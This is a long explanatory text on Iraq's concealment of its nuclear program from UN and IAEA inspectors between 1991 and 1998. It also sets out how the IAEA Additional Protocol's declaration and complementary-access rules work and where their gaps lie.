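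The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported a complaint from Iraq's ambassador to the UN that some inspectors were behaving "as if they are a colonial power". But Iraq could not easily explain away the photographs. The UN sent a delegation, including Blix, to Baghdad, and pressure for tougher sanctions grew. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had worked on EMIS, centrifuges and chemical enrichment, and that it had separated plutonium. It still insisted that it had complied with the NPT.

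Iraq also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium. The total includes imports from Niger and Portugal, and Iraq had declared ore concentrate from both countries before the war, although Thorne describes all of the uranium as previously unreported.

Inspectors spent much of the rest of July in the desert, checking equipment that Iraq had buried there. Iraqi crews had tried to blow up some of the EMIS magnets, but the metal was too thick.

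### The documents in Baghdad

Iraq had admitted to enriching uranium but still denied that it had tried to build a bomb. A fourth team, in the country from 27 July to 10 August, visited Al Atheer, a site that seemed suitable for making bomb parts. Iraq said the site produced materials, and the equipment there could be used for either purpose. Written records might have settled the question, but Iraqi staff had removed nearly all paper from the sites before inspectors arrived.

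Intelligence sources then pointed the inspectors to two buildings in central Baghdad that held records of the weapons program, which Iraq called Petrochemical 3. One was across the street from hotels where the inspectors had been staying for months. Kay returned with 45 specialists, the largest nuclear team so far.

At dawn on 23 September, the inspectors entered the first building and found reports on an implosion weapon, including design calculations and experiments with explosives. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back by force and kept them for about six hours. Iraq later said it had used the time to catalog them and remove those from the group that designed the weapon. The inspectors still secured papers showing that Al Atheer's real purpose was to develop and make nuclear weapons.

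The next morning the inspectors searched the second building and found personnel and procurement records. This time they refused to hand anything over to the Iraqis. Some walked out with papers and computer disks hidden in their clothes, and the Iraqis then held the team in the parking lot for four days, in front of television cameras. While they waited, inspectors read documents to headquarters over the telephone.

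The United Nations chronology attributes the inspectors' release on 28 September to a statement in which the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement action. Davis and Kay describe a compromise in which both sides copied the papers. The two accounts are compatible, since the threat may have made the compromise acceptable.

About 70,000 pages went to Vienna for translation. On 14 October Iraq admitted that it had done research on nuclear weapons, and a week later it admitted that it had built Al Atheer partly for that work. Foreign intelligence had supplied the addresses, but nobody outside Iraq would have known what the files contained if inspectors had not been in the building.

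### Destruction and removal

The IAEA began destroying equipment in October 1991, during its seventh mission. Iraqi soldiers usually did the physical work while inspectors supervised. At Al Atheer, between April and June 1992, they blew up the production buildings and filled a test bunker with concrete and scrap iron.

By the IAEA's count, the campaign across Iraq demolished more than 50,000 square meters of floor space. It also destroyed or disabled more than 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of specialized alloys. Most of this work was complete by November 1992, and little remained to destroy after that except items Iraq handed over from 1995 on. The nuclear material took longer to remove because the heavily irradiated fuel was harder to handle.

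| Material | When it left Iraq |
|---|---|
| About 6 grams of plutonium that Iraq had separated in secret | September 1991 |
| Fresh Soviet reactor fuel, highly enriched | Shipments on 15 and 17 November 1991 |
| Remaining fresh and slightly irradiated fuel | By June 1992 |
| Highly irradiated fuel | Two shipments, December 1993 to February 1994 |

In *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate counted 34 IAEA teams and 573 site inspections between May 1991 and July 1997, not including routine monitoring. Iraq had an interest in a high figure because it was arguing that it had met its obligations and that sanctions should end.

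### What willing states would not sign

Some of the methods that worked in 1991 did not depend on Iraq's defeat. States can agree to surprise visits, interviews and sampling, and INFCIRC/153 already allowed some unannounced inspections at declared plants. Governments can pass intelligence to inspectors without a war. In the 1990s, states voluntarily negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit every building on a nuclear site and, if they have questions, other locations. Rosenthal and colleagues note that Iraq's defeat did help those talks by leaving Iraq unable to influence them.

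Inspectors in Iraq could visit a site without any evidence of prohibited work there. From 1996, the IAEA and UNSCOM jointly inspected sites merely for having equipment that could serve a weapons program. They made more than 40 such visits, according to an IAEA report that the United Nations (1997) circulated. A government with military or commercial secrets would be unlikely to accept such inspections across its entire territory.

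The power to destroy equipment would be harder still to negotiate. States sometimes agree to destroy weapons they have declared, but in Iraq the Security Council ruled in February 1992 that UNSCOM alone would decide which items had to be destroyed. The Council also made Iraq liable for the full cost of the inspections. When Iraq refused to sell oil under UN control to pay for them, the UN drew on Iraqi assets frozen in foreign banks.

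Even with all these powers, inspectors often could not get into sites. Davis and Kay note that inspectors had no armed escort and worked under the effective control of Iraqi security forces, so their access depended on constant negotiation and the Security Council's support. In January 1993 Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft. After the Council warned of "serious consequences" and France, Britain and the United States bombed sites in southern Iraq, Iraq let the flights resume. A treaty that gave inspectors the same right of entry would be worth much less without a credible penalty for refusal.

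Sanctions on Iraq were also unusual because they were already in force. Ending them required the Council's agreement, so any permanent member could veto their removal. Under an ordinary treaty, a state that breaks the rules faces no sanctions until other governments agree to impose them, and if the case goes to the Council, one friendly permanent member can veto them.

Permanent sanctions can also discourage honesty. Hymans reports that Robert Einhorn, a former American official, admitted to Harrer that Washington had deliberately prolonged the IAEA's work to justify keeping the sanctions. If Iraq's leaders suspected this, they had less to gain by telling the truth.

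Harrer thinks the IAEA's courtesy drew more and better information from Iraqi scientists than UNSCOM's aggressive searches did. That would be encouraging for a treaty, since inspectors can be courteous without a military victory. But UNSCOM was looking for chemical and biological weapons, which are easier to hide than the nuclear program's huge magnets. And in 1991 the nuclear inspectors got their best evidence by arriving unannounced at Fallujah and by refusing to give back the files in Baghdad.

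## What Iraq went on hiding from 1991 to 1998

By October 1991 inspectors had the legal right to enter any building in Iraq, and they had found the EMIS equipment and the files on bomb design. But Iraq hid its main centrifuge site and most of its technical records for about four more years. It had also destroyed many weapons in secret. By 1998 the nuclear inspectors knew of no significant error in Iraq's declaration, but they could not show that it was complete. Some governments later took the gaps as a sign of hidden weapons.

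### The orders of 1991

At the end of May 1991, about a week after the first nuclear inspectors had finished, Hussein Kamel told his staff to collect all documents and equipment that pointed to violations of the NPT. Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and ran Iraq's weapons industries. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, pieced the order together in *Nuclear* (2004). Iraqi managers moved the material to hiding places and told researchers to dispose of their laboratories, some of which reappeared in universities. Kamel also wanted a senior scientist to keep at least one full set of the nuclear documents and some of the equipment.

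Iraqi officials later told UNSCOM a similar story, which UNSCOM reported in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). They said that in the summer of 1991 the directors of weapons sites had very little time to pack their important documents, mostly on production technology. Men from the security services then collected the boxes without bringing written orders or leaving receipts, so the directors had no paperwork to show where the files had gone.

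Iraq gave conflicting accounts of who directed the concealment. In May 1997 its officials told the IAEA that in June 1991 the government had set up a committee under Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz to limit the effects of the NPT violation. When the IAEA asked for details, Jaffar, the former head of the program, said he needed clearance to answer. Iraq then denied that the committee had ever existed. The IAEA kept pressing because such a committee might still be in charge of concealment, according to an IAEA briefing forwarded to the Security Council in *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1997).

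In the same summer of 1991, Iraq destroyed missiles and chemical and biological weapons with no inspectors present, although the Council required international supervision. It did not tell UNSCOM about the missiles until March 1992, and it did not admit until 1995 that it had ever had biological weapons. It also claimed to have destroyed the records. UNSCOM asked for evidence of the order to destroy them and never got it. Its staff did not believe a government would burn every record of programs that had cost billions of dollars.

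### Declaring what inspectors already knew

The Council had demanded a "full, final and complete" disclosure of each program, and Iraq submitted one version after another. According to the IAEA's briefing, Iraq tried to disclose only what it thought the inspectors already knew.

Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate wrote in a paper that the IAEA circulated that it had submitted a 60-page history of the nuclear program. About 150 experts from IAEA member states reviewed the history, and Iraq responded to their comments with a version of about 100 pages near the end of 1992. As late as August 1995, Iraq still insisted that it had developed its centrifuges at Tuwaitha, although the main site was Rashdiya. The reviewers could judge whether the machines described in the history would work, but they had little chance of noticing a site that it left out.

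Iraq falsified its missile account as well. It declared that it had destroyed 89 Scud-type missiles in 1991, but it had destroyed only 83. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had added six to cover up undeclared tests and its own production of engines. On biological weapons, Iraq admitted only limited research until July 1995. It then acknowledged making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons, and in mid-August it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with them.

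### Hussein Kamel and the chicken farm

Between those two admissions, on 7 August 1995, Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan, which gave him asylum. Iraq had been threatening to end cooperation unless the Council moved toward lifting sanctions by 31 August. A week after Kamel left, Iraq dropped the deadline and invited the inspectors back. Its officials now said he had hidden information without the leadership's knowledge.

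On 20 August, shortly before leaving Baghdad, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, complained publicly that Iraq had told him a great deal but had not handed over a single document to support it. An Iraqi general then asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that the general said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekéus and his team found boxes holding well over half a million pages, along with microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and prohibited parts. Most of the paper concerned the nuclear program.

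The find disproved Iraq's claim to have destroyed its records, but the inspectors suspected that someone had chosen what to leave there. The boxes contained nothing from the headquarters of the weapons industries. The IAEA wondered whether Iraq had left duplicates and low-value equipment to match whatever Kamel might reveal, so that it could keep more valuable material.

Even so, Iraq released much more information about its centrifuges and the explosive part of the bomb. It also admitted to the crash program of August 1990, which inspectors had not uncovered in four years. Several hundred pages from the farm described purchases abroad by the Mukhabarat, Iraq's intelligence service. Iraqi officials first denied that the Mukhabarat had any role, then said its role was very small when inspectors showed them copies of Iraq's own papers.

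The same files mentioned foreigners who had offered to help with the nuclear program. One offer, according to the Iraq Survey Group, came from a representative of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani centrifuge engineer. In 1996 a senior official told the IAEA that he kept a file of such offers and would soon hand it over. After that, the person responsible for the file was always on vacation, on sick leave or otherwise unavailable, and in July 1997 Iraq said that the file no longer existed. The offers concerned the IAEA because Iraq might have found someone willing to sell it finished bomb material, and then there would have been no enrichment plant to detect.

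Two days after the visit to the farm, Ekéus and Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA met Kamel in Amman. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons but had kept plans for making them again. He said that nuclear work had stopped, though "blueprints are still there on microfiches". He also said that staff had taken documents home, and that the Special Guards, who protected Saddam, moved two missile launchers around and stored them with computer disks about the nuclear program. When Zifferero asked why Iraq had concealed Rashdiya, Kamel replied that the strategy was to hide sites.

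Kamel was an imperfect witness. He denied that there had been a crash program, and he took credit for ordering the chemical weapons destroyed. But he told the inspectors that he would work against Saddam's government, so he had no obvious motive for making it look disarmed. He returned to Iraq in February 1996, and gunmen killed him within days.

### Guards, palaces and spies

In 1996 UNSCOM began to investigate the people doing the hiding. The Washington Institute, an American research group, identifies them as the Special Republican Guard, which also protected the regime. Standoffs at the Guard's bases followed in March and June. Ekéus and Aziz then agreed that UNSCOM could enter every facility but would respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns. Iraqi officials could now cite those concerns at the gate, and they continued to obstruct inspectors.

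The dispute began to affect the nuclear inspectors in October 1997, when Iraq refused to work with Americans. The IAEA withdrew its monitors for a week in November. When they returned, they carried out 49 inspections and radiation surveys in ten days to check what Iraq had done in their absence. They found no prohibited work, and Iraq had declared every movement of equipment that they detected.

Iraq had also designated some places as presidential sites. In February 1998 Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, negotiated special procedures for entering them, and a group that included 15 IAEA experts visited them from 26 March to 3 April. They saw no immediate sign of prohibited nuclear work. This is weak evidence about what the sites had held earlier, because Iraq had a month to empty them before the visits.

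Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. UNSCOM had a reason to listen, because the guards it suspected of moving files and missiles used those channels. But the same guards protected Saddam, so recordings useful to inspectors could also help a foreign government find him. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, later accused the CIA and the US government of undermining UNSCOM and so keeping sanctions in place longer than necessary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iraq Nuclear Chronology* (2011) says he also blamed Baghdad for obstruction.

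By then the inspections had ended. On 5 August 1998 Iraq suspended its cooperation with UNSCOM and the IAEA. It still let the IAEA take environmental samples and visit sites that Iraq routinely declared, but it refused access to other sites and blocked any investigation of the old program. This largely returned the nuclear inspectors to the arrangement of the 1980s. On 31 October Iraq stopped UNSCOM's work altogether. It relented in mid-November under threat of attack, but a month later UNSCOM reported that it still could not do its job. Annan gave the Council options that included allowing Iraq more time. On 16 December the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Inspectors did not return until November 2002.

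### What had ended and what Iraq had kept

*The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998) set out what the IAEA knew in August, four months before the inspectors left. After Saddam's government fell, the Iraq Survey Group could compare such judgments with what it found.

| Subject | IAEA, August 1998 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Making bomb material | No sign of any practical capability | Iraq had rebuilt none after 1991 |
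| Centrifuge parts | Could not rule out hidden components | The former head of the centrifuge program had kept some |
| Documents | Could not rule out hidden copies | Two enrichment scientists had kept some |
| Bomb design | Could not be sure of detecting computer studies | No apparent progress since 1991 |
| Expertise | Many experienced staff remained | Iraq tried to retain them, but their knowledge decayed |

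The IAEA's caution on nuclear matters was well judged. It had warned that it might miss centrifuge components and copies of documents, and these were what turned up. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge program, had buried components and documents in his garden in Baghdad. An engineer from the EMIS program had also kept some. The Iraq Survey Group is inconsistent about whether the two had permission. In its key findings it says they apparently acted on their own, but later it reports their claim of official approval. Kamel's 1991 order that a senior scientist keep a set makes the claim more plausible, at least for the early years.

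Obeidi's cache could have shortened the research for a new program, but Iraq would still have had to build thousands of centrifuges and produce tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. The government also forbade former weapons scientists to leave their jobs or the country, and raised their pay in the late 1990s. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991, though senior Iraqis assumed he would restart it once sanctions were lifted.

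By August 1998 the IAEA's monitors had made almost 1,500 inspections, most of them unannounced, and had surveyed rivers and former nuclear sites for radiation. They were very unlikely to miss a plant as large as Tarmiya, so their failure to find one was strong evidence that none existed. Inspectors had also reported nothing wrong before 1991, but they had looked only at declared sites. Even the wider search could easily have missed something as small as a barrel hidden in a garden.

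### Why secret destruction cannot be proved afterward

When inspectors watch a weapon being destroyed, they can subtract it from the stock. Suppose instead that a state imported 100 missiles, fired 60 in a war and says it blew up the other 40 in the desert with no inspectors present. Inspectors dig and identify the remains of 34. The explosion may have left too little of the other six to recognize, or the state may have used them in unrecorded tests or hidden them in a shed. More digging might account for some of the six, but if it finds nothing, inspectors still cannot rule out that the state kept them.

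If the state can also build missiles, even finding all 40 would not prove that it has no more, because inspectors don't know how many it had to begin with. UNSCOM faced this problem once Iraq admitted to making its own engines, and UNSCOM said it had no firm basis for a reliable count. Documents are even harder to account for, since Iraq could have burned a file in front of inspectors and kept a copy.

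The IAEA wanted documents showing when and how Iraq had abandoned its nuclear program. Iraq answered that no decree had created the program, so it had not needed one to end it. That may have been true, but it left the IAEA with nothing to check. The IAEA told the UN Security Council in 1997 that some uncertainty was inevitable and that deciding how much to accept was a policy judgment, not a technical one.

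Iraq's admissions in 1995 made its account more complete, but they also proved that its earlier accounts had been lies. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders had no good choice, because further revelations made the lifting of sanctions unlikely and continued denial prevented it. The UN could have eased this dilemma by promising some sanctions relief for each verified disclosure, though Iraq might then have rationed its disclosures even more carefully.

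### The false alarm of 2002–2003

The discoveries of 1991 led Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee to conclude that Iraq could have had a bomb by 1993, two years earlier than it had estimated before the war. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, British analysts then tended to assess Iraq's potential on a worst-case basis. As early as July 1991 they wrote that, "given our lack of intelligence", they could not exclude that Iraq had produced more bomb material than they had believed. Assuming the worst was reasonable a few months after the war, but much less so after seven years of inspections.

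In 2002 the American and British governments claimed that Iraq was again seeking nuclear weapons. Their evidence included aluminum tubes, supposedly for centrifuges, and reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. Some of the documents behind the uranium story were forgeries. Inspectors returned that November, and in March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991 or resumed work on centrifuges.

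Kamel's testimony had been available all along. Supporters of the war had cited his defection as proof that Iraq hid weapons, but the public learned only weeks before the invasion that he had also said Iraq destroyed them. The CIA called that report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", as Democracy Now! noted at the time, but UNSCOM's record of the interview shows that he did say this.

Misread gaps in Iraq's records only partly explain the 2003 invasion. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) describes a continuing dispute between scholars who think fear of weapons and terrorism drove the decision and others who think Washington mainly wanted to preserve and extend its dominance. Braut-Hegghammer found that in 2002 and 2003 Iraqi officials worried that admitting to past deception would strengthen the case for war. They also struggled to make their own subordinates cooperate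 with the inspectors. Obeidi handed over his centrifuge parts only after Baghdad had fallen.

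## What states must declare and where inspectors may go under the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol is a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model text, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. By the end of 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), reports that Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force.

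A state that accepts the protocol has to tell the IAEA about a good deal of work that involves no nuclear material, and let inspectors into places where it has declared none. Before 1997, a government with a secret program could build and spin empty centrifuges without telling the IAEA. Under the protocol, it has to lie to hide that work. It presumably will, but the IAEA can compare the false statement with satellite images, foreign sales records and the rest of the declaration.

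### Research, buildings and factories

Article 2 of the protocol lists what the state must declare, starting with research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, wherever the government funds it, authorizes it or has it done. The state must give the location and a general description of this research. Enrichment programs often begin with this kind of work. If a state declares none and its laboratories then order centrifuge bearings, the IAEA has reason to question the declaration. The duty is weaker for private research. It covers only enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain wastes, and the government need only make "every reasonable effort" to report it.

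The state supplies a map of each nuclear site and describes every building on it, including its use and, if not obvious from that use, its contents. This could expose a laboratory that separates plutonium next to a declared reactor. If the state called the laboratory a warehouse, it would have difficulty explaining a tall ventilation stack on the roof.

The state draws the boundary of the site, but it must include service buildings located with the nuclear facility, such as waste stores and hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material). The IAEA can identify places outside the boundary that seem to serve the site and ask who works there and what they do. Here too, the state only has to make a reasonable effort to answer.

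The state must also describe the scale of operations at every location that does work listed in Annex I of the protocol, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes or building hot cells. Mayhew, in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, describes the listed activities as chokepoints on the way to weapons-usable material. The scale can reveal a surplus. If a factory makes 5,000 rotor tubes a year and the country's only declared enrichment plant needs 1,000, the IAEA will want to know where the other 4,000 went.

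### Ore, exempted material and waste

The protocol extends to uranium mines and ore mills, which the older rules left out. The state must declare the location, status and capacity of each one, and the country's total yearly output. It must also declare any place that holds more than 10 tonnes of uranium not yet pure enough for full safeguards. If its smaller stocks of more than 1 tonne each add up to more than 10 tonnes, it must declare the total. It must also declare imports and exports for non-nuclear uses if they exceed 10 tonnes a year.

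Suppose a country's mills produce 300 tonnes of uranium over three years. It exports 200 tonnes and declares stocks of 40. The other 60 tonnes, about six significant quantities, may have gone to a secret conversion plant. But the protocol does not require detailed accounts for this material, so a gap of a few tonnes could easily be an error. Stores of 1 tonne or less also don't count toward the total, so a state could in theory keep enough ore concentrate for a bomb in a dozen sheds and declare none of it.

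States must now report the location, quantity and use of material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards. Iraq got about half of its secretly separated plutonium from exempted fuel. States must also report on waste that the IAEA has released from safeguards if it contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Someone could recover bomb material from such waste, so states must announce any further processing 180 days in advance.

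### Exports and ten-year plans

Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear materials for reactors, enrichment, reprocessing and related work. A state that exports any of these must tell the IAEA what it sold, how much, when, and where the buyer intends to use it. This is probably the hardest part of the system for a cheating state to evade, because the information comes from the seller's government. The buyer's government does not have to report the purchase, but it must confirm or correct the details if the IAEA asks. Rosenthal and colleagues mention that IAEA staff had also suggested verifying certain imports, an idea that was dropped before the formal negotiations.

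The EU's version of the protocol leaves a gap in export reporting because it covers only exports out of the Community. If a German firm ships listed equipment to Spain, no report is required. The Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998) reproduces this version, which 13 member states and the European Atomic Energy Community signed.

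States also submit their general plans for developing the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, once their authorities have approved them. A state won't list a secret enrichment plant, but inspectors can compare the plans with its other activities. A laboratory that studies enrichment looks odd in a country that plans to buy all its fuel abroad, especially if the plans include no reactors.

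### How old the information can be

A state's first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. The state updates it by 15 May each year to cover the previous calendar year, or reports that nothing has changed. Export reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) gives states a common layout.

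These deadlines allow long delays. A state that puts up a building on a nuclear site on 2 January 2026 need not declare it until 15 May 2027, more than 16 months later. A report of an export made on 2 January can take until the end of May to reach the IAEA. The IAEA may ask for clarification of any entry, but the protocol sets no general deadline for the state to answer.

### Three kinds of place

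The protocol calls its visits "complementary access". Article 5 says where inspectors may go, and Article 4 gives the grounds.

| Place | Ground for a visit | If the state says it cannot give access |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site; declared mines, ore stocks, exempted material and waste | To make sure that nothing undeclared is there | The text offers no alternative |
| Declared places elsewhere, such as research centers, Annex I factories and the destinations of imported equipment | A question or inconsistency about the declaration | It must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means, without delay |
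| Any other location the IAEA specifies | A question or inconsistency about the declaration | It must try to do so at adjacent locations or by other means, without delay |

Inspectors can also enter former nuclear facilities, to confirm that the owner has removed or disabled the essential equipment.

The IAEA can choose to inspect a building on a nuclear site without suspecting anything, for example because nobody has looked inside it for years. Away from nuclear sites, mines and stocks, it needs a question to resolve, which may come from a satellite image, another government or the state's own paperwork. This requirement is much easier to meet than the one for a special inspection, because the Director General does not have to persuade the Board first.

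Under Article 4, the IAEA also "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the information in the declaration. Inspectors therefore cannot check every entry each year, as they do with the fuel in a declared plant. States did not want the protocol to become a second round of routine inspections, and the preamble states that the IAEA should keep visits to the minimum needed.

The restriction means that many entries go unchecked for long periods, but a fixed schedule would let a cheating state predict inspections. The IAEA can still visit any declared mine or any building on a site if it has a reason connected with undeclared work. If the visits become frequent, an unwilling state could argue that the IAEA is checking entries "systematically".

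### From a question to a visit

If the IAEA finds an inconsistency, it normally asks the state to explain before it requests access. It can request access first if a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, for example because someone might remove evidence. In either case, it must not draw a conclusion about the inconsistency until the state has had a chance to explain.

The IAEA must then give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and a list of what the inspectors will do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, this also applies to places the state never declared. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for an ordinary inspection or a design check, the IAEA need give only two hours' notice to visit any other building there, and in exceptional circumstances it may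 give less.

Such short notice would be useless if inspectors had to wait for visas, so the state must, within a month of a request, issue visas valid for at least a year. A newly approved inspector is accepted automatically unless the state rejects them within three months. Under the older agreement, the inspector had to wait for the state to accept.

Visits take place in working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and its officials may come along if they do not cause delay. What the inspectors may do depends on the place:

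- On a nuclear site they can look around, collect environmental samples, use radiation detectors and apply seals.
- At mines, ore stocks and stores of exempted material or waste, they can also count items, measure and sample the material, and read the records that show where it came from and went.
- At research centers, factories and import destinations, they can look, sample, use detectors and examine production and shipping records.
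- Anywhere else, they start with environmental samples. They may go on to look around and use detectors only if the results leave the question open.

The rule for the last group is somewhat artificial, since an inspector who wipes dust from a machine will almost certainly see the machine too, but it limits what the team can demand to be shown. The protocol also gives inspectors no explicit right to interview staff or to search files for weapon designs, both of which had been important in Iraq.

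Under Article 7, a state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, maintain safety and security, or withhold information that would help others build weapons. Officials may cover a control panel, for example, or show inspectors only part of a production line. The state can say in its declaration where it expects to request managed access. The arrangements must still let inspectors credibly establish that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity, so a state cannot properly use Article 7 to keep them out altogether.

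Article 8 lets a state offer more access than the protocol requires, or ask the IAEA to visit a particular place. A falsely accused government could use this to clear its name quickly. After visiting a site to settle a question, the IAEA has 60 days to tell the state what it did. It reports what it found within 30 days of establishing the results.

### When a state refuses

The protocol contains no penalties of its own. Article 1 carries over the relevant provisions of the safeguards agreement, so a refusal goes to the Board of Governors and perhaps on to the UN Security Council, as it would with a special inspection.

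A state that refused inspectors access to a nuclear site would clearly be in breach. Elsewhere, a state can claim that it is unable to give access, perhaps because the building belongs to the army, and offer samples from outside the fence instead. The IAEA would then have to show that those samples would not resolve its question. This could take weeks, during which the state could remove evidence.

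Cleaning up a site does not always remove the evidence. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran. The IAEA's Director General said in 2025 that Iran had tried to sanitize these locations. Iran had signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. The IAEA (2025) reports that Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021, along with its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal.

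### How often inspectors go

Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities of all kinds in 2024. Most of these were ordinary inspections of declared material, so the number of complementary access visits was much lower than the total.

Complementary access is unlikely to become common soon. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) names it as the main fieldwork for detecting undeclared steps toward a bomb, alongside analysis at headquarters. But the safeguards department has to stay within its existing resources. By mid-2025 it had written or revised its inspection plans for 45 states under a new method, and in almost all of them it expected to make no more field visits than before.

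### A worked example

Suppose two states have protocols in force, and on 10 February a firm in the first ships 40 frequency changers to the second. Frequency changers are power supplies that drive centrifuge motors at very high speed, and they are on the Annex II list. The exporting government reports the sale by 30 May and gives the address of the factory where the buyer intends to use them.

An analyst at the IAEA compares the report with the buyer state's declaration, which mentions no centrifuge research or manufacture. The state did not have to report the purchase, but nothing it has declared explains why it needs this equipment. On 15 June the IAEA asks the state to confirm the import. The state has 60 days to reply, and on 14 August it confirms that the units went to a factory that makes textile machines, which also need fast motors.

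This explanation could be true. The IAEA asks why the factory bought a model designed for centrifuges, and the owner says he got it cheaply. The IAEA requests access to resolve the inconsistency and gives 24 hours' notice. On 3 September, inspectors walk through the factory and take samples. The owner has covered a new loom, which managed access allows. The inspectors find 15 frequency changers on test benches. Shipping records show that the other 25 went to a hall 40 km away that is not in the declaration.

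The inspectors cannot go to the hall that afternoon because their notice covers only the factory. Unless the state invites them, the IAEA must send another notice and wait at least 24 hours. At the hall, the inspectors first wipe dust from floors, walls and ducts.

If the laboratory finds particles of enriched uranium, and the state has never declared any, the IAEA has strong evidence of undeclared enrichment. It asks the state for an explanation and, if the answer is not credible, reports to the Board. If the samples are clean, the hall may have no nuclear purpose, or it may hold centrifuges that have never contained uranium. Inspectors can return to look around, because centrifuges would contradict the declaration even if no particles were found.

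Nearly seven months passed between the shipment and the first visit. The 24-hour notice added little to the delay compared with the time allowed for the export report and the reply. If the state had denied the import, the IAEA would have had no confirmed destination and would have had to treat the factory as a place outside the declaration, where inspectors begin by taking samples.

It also mattered that the seller's government knew about the sale and reported it, since a smuggler would not have told the government. Some governments outside the full system do report exports. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024) notes that Russia and China, whose protocols give inspectors no physical access to facilities, must still report nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. India's protocol also covers nuclear-related exports.

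### Equipment lists from the 1990s

An export report can alert the IAEA only if the exported item is on the list in Annex II of the protocol. To avoid negotiating a new list, the negotiators took Annex II from the 1996 version of one that the IAEA was already using for voluntary reports. That list came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries.

Mayhew found that in the 25 years to 2022 the Board had never used the procedure for updating the annexes, though it should be easy to use. The Board sets up an expert working group open to all member states and decides on the group's advice. Four months after the decision, the changes bind every state with a protocol. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where Mayhew works, examined 38 technologies that the annexes did not cover and published case studies of 12.

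One was electrorefining, which separates spent fuel by a different method from the one the list mostly describes. Another was the valves that control uranium gas in a centrifuge plant. The entry on reactor coolant pumps cites an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997, so exporters may report the wrong pumps. The list may also be too long in places. High-purity graphite is now much easier to get, and Mayhew thinks experts might decide that reporting it no longer helps.

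An early draft of Annex I included plants that make beryllium metal or boron-10 or recover tritium. Tritium is a component of some advanced nuclear weapons, and all three materials also have other uses. The negotiators disagreed about whether such dual-use items belonged in the annex and left them out, but they also rejected a proposal to exclude them permanently from Annex II.

The gaps in Annex II are probably more harmful than those in Annex I. A state hiding a centrifuge factory would leave it out of its declaration however well the experts had drafted Annex I, but a foreign supplier who sold the state valves in good faith would report them if Annex II listed them. Mayhew fears that the longer the Board leaves the procedure for amending the annexes unused, the more political any attempt to use it will become.

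### The protocol applied to Iraq in 1990

The table shows how inspectors might have reached each site if Iraq had accepted the protocol before 1990 and then lied about its secret work wherever it could.

| Site | What Iraq would have had to declare | How inspectors could get in | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha, other buildings | Every building on the site and its use | On two hours' notice during any inspection | Exposed |
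| Al Qaim, ore processing | Capacity and status, with output in the national total | As a declared ore plant, or after a question | Exposed if Iraq's figures did not add up |
| Al Jesira, conversion | The plant, already under the old rules | Only after a question | Exposed with a tip |
| Tarmiya, EMIS | The plant, already under the old rules | Only after a question | Exposed with a tip |
| Ash Sharqat, copy of Tarmiya | Its place in any approved ten-year plan | Only after a question | Empty buildings |
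| Rashdiya, centrifuge development | Research, even before uranium went in | Only after a question | Probably missed |
| Al Furat, centrifuge factory | Manufacture, once it began | Only after a question | Probably missed |
| Al Atheer, bomb design | Nothing about the weapon itself | Only after a question, and with samples first | Probably missed |

Under the Additional Protocol, Iraq would have had to describe building 80 at Tuwaitha, where its large separators were running, and inspectors could have asked to see it during a visit to the reactors. The same would have been true of the shielded building where chemists prepared to extract uranium from reactor fuel in late 1990. The IAEA could have requested access at any time instead of waiting for its next six-monthly check of the fuel.

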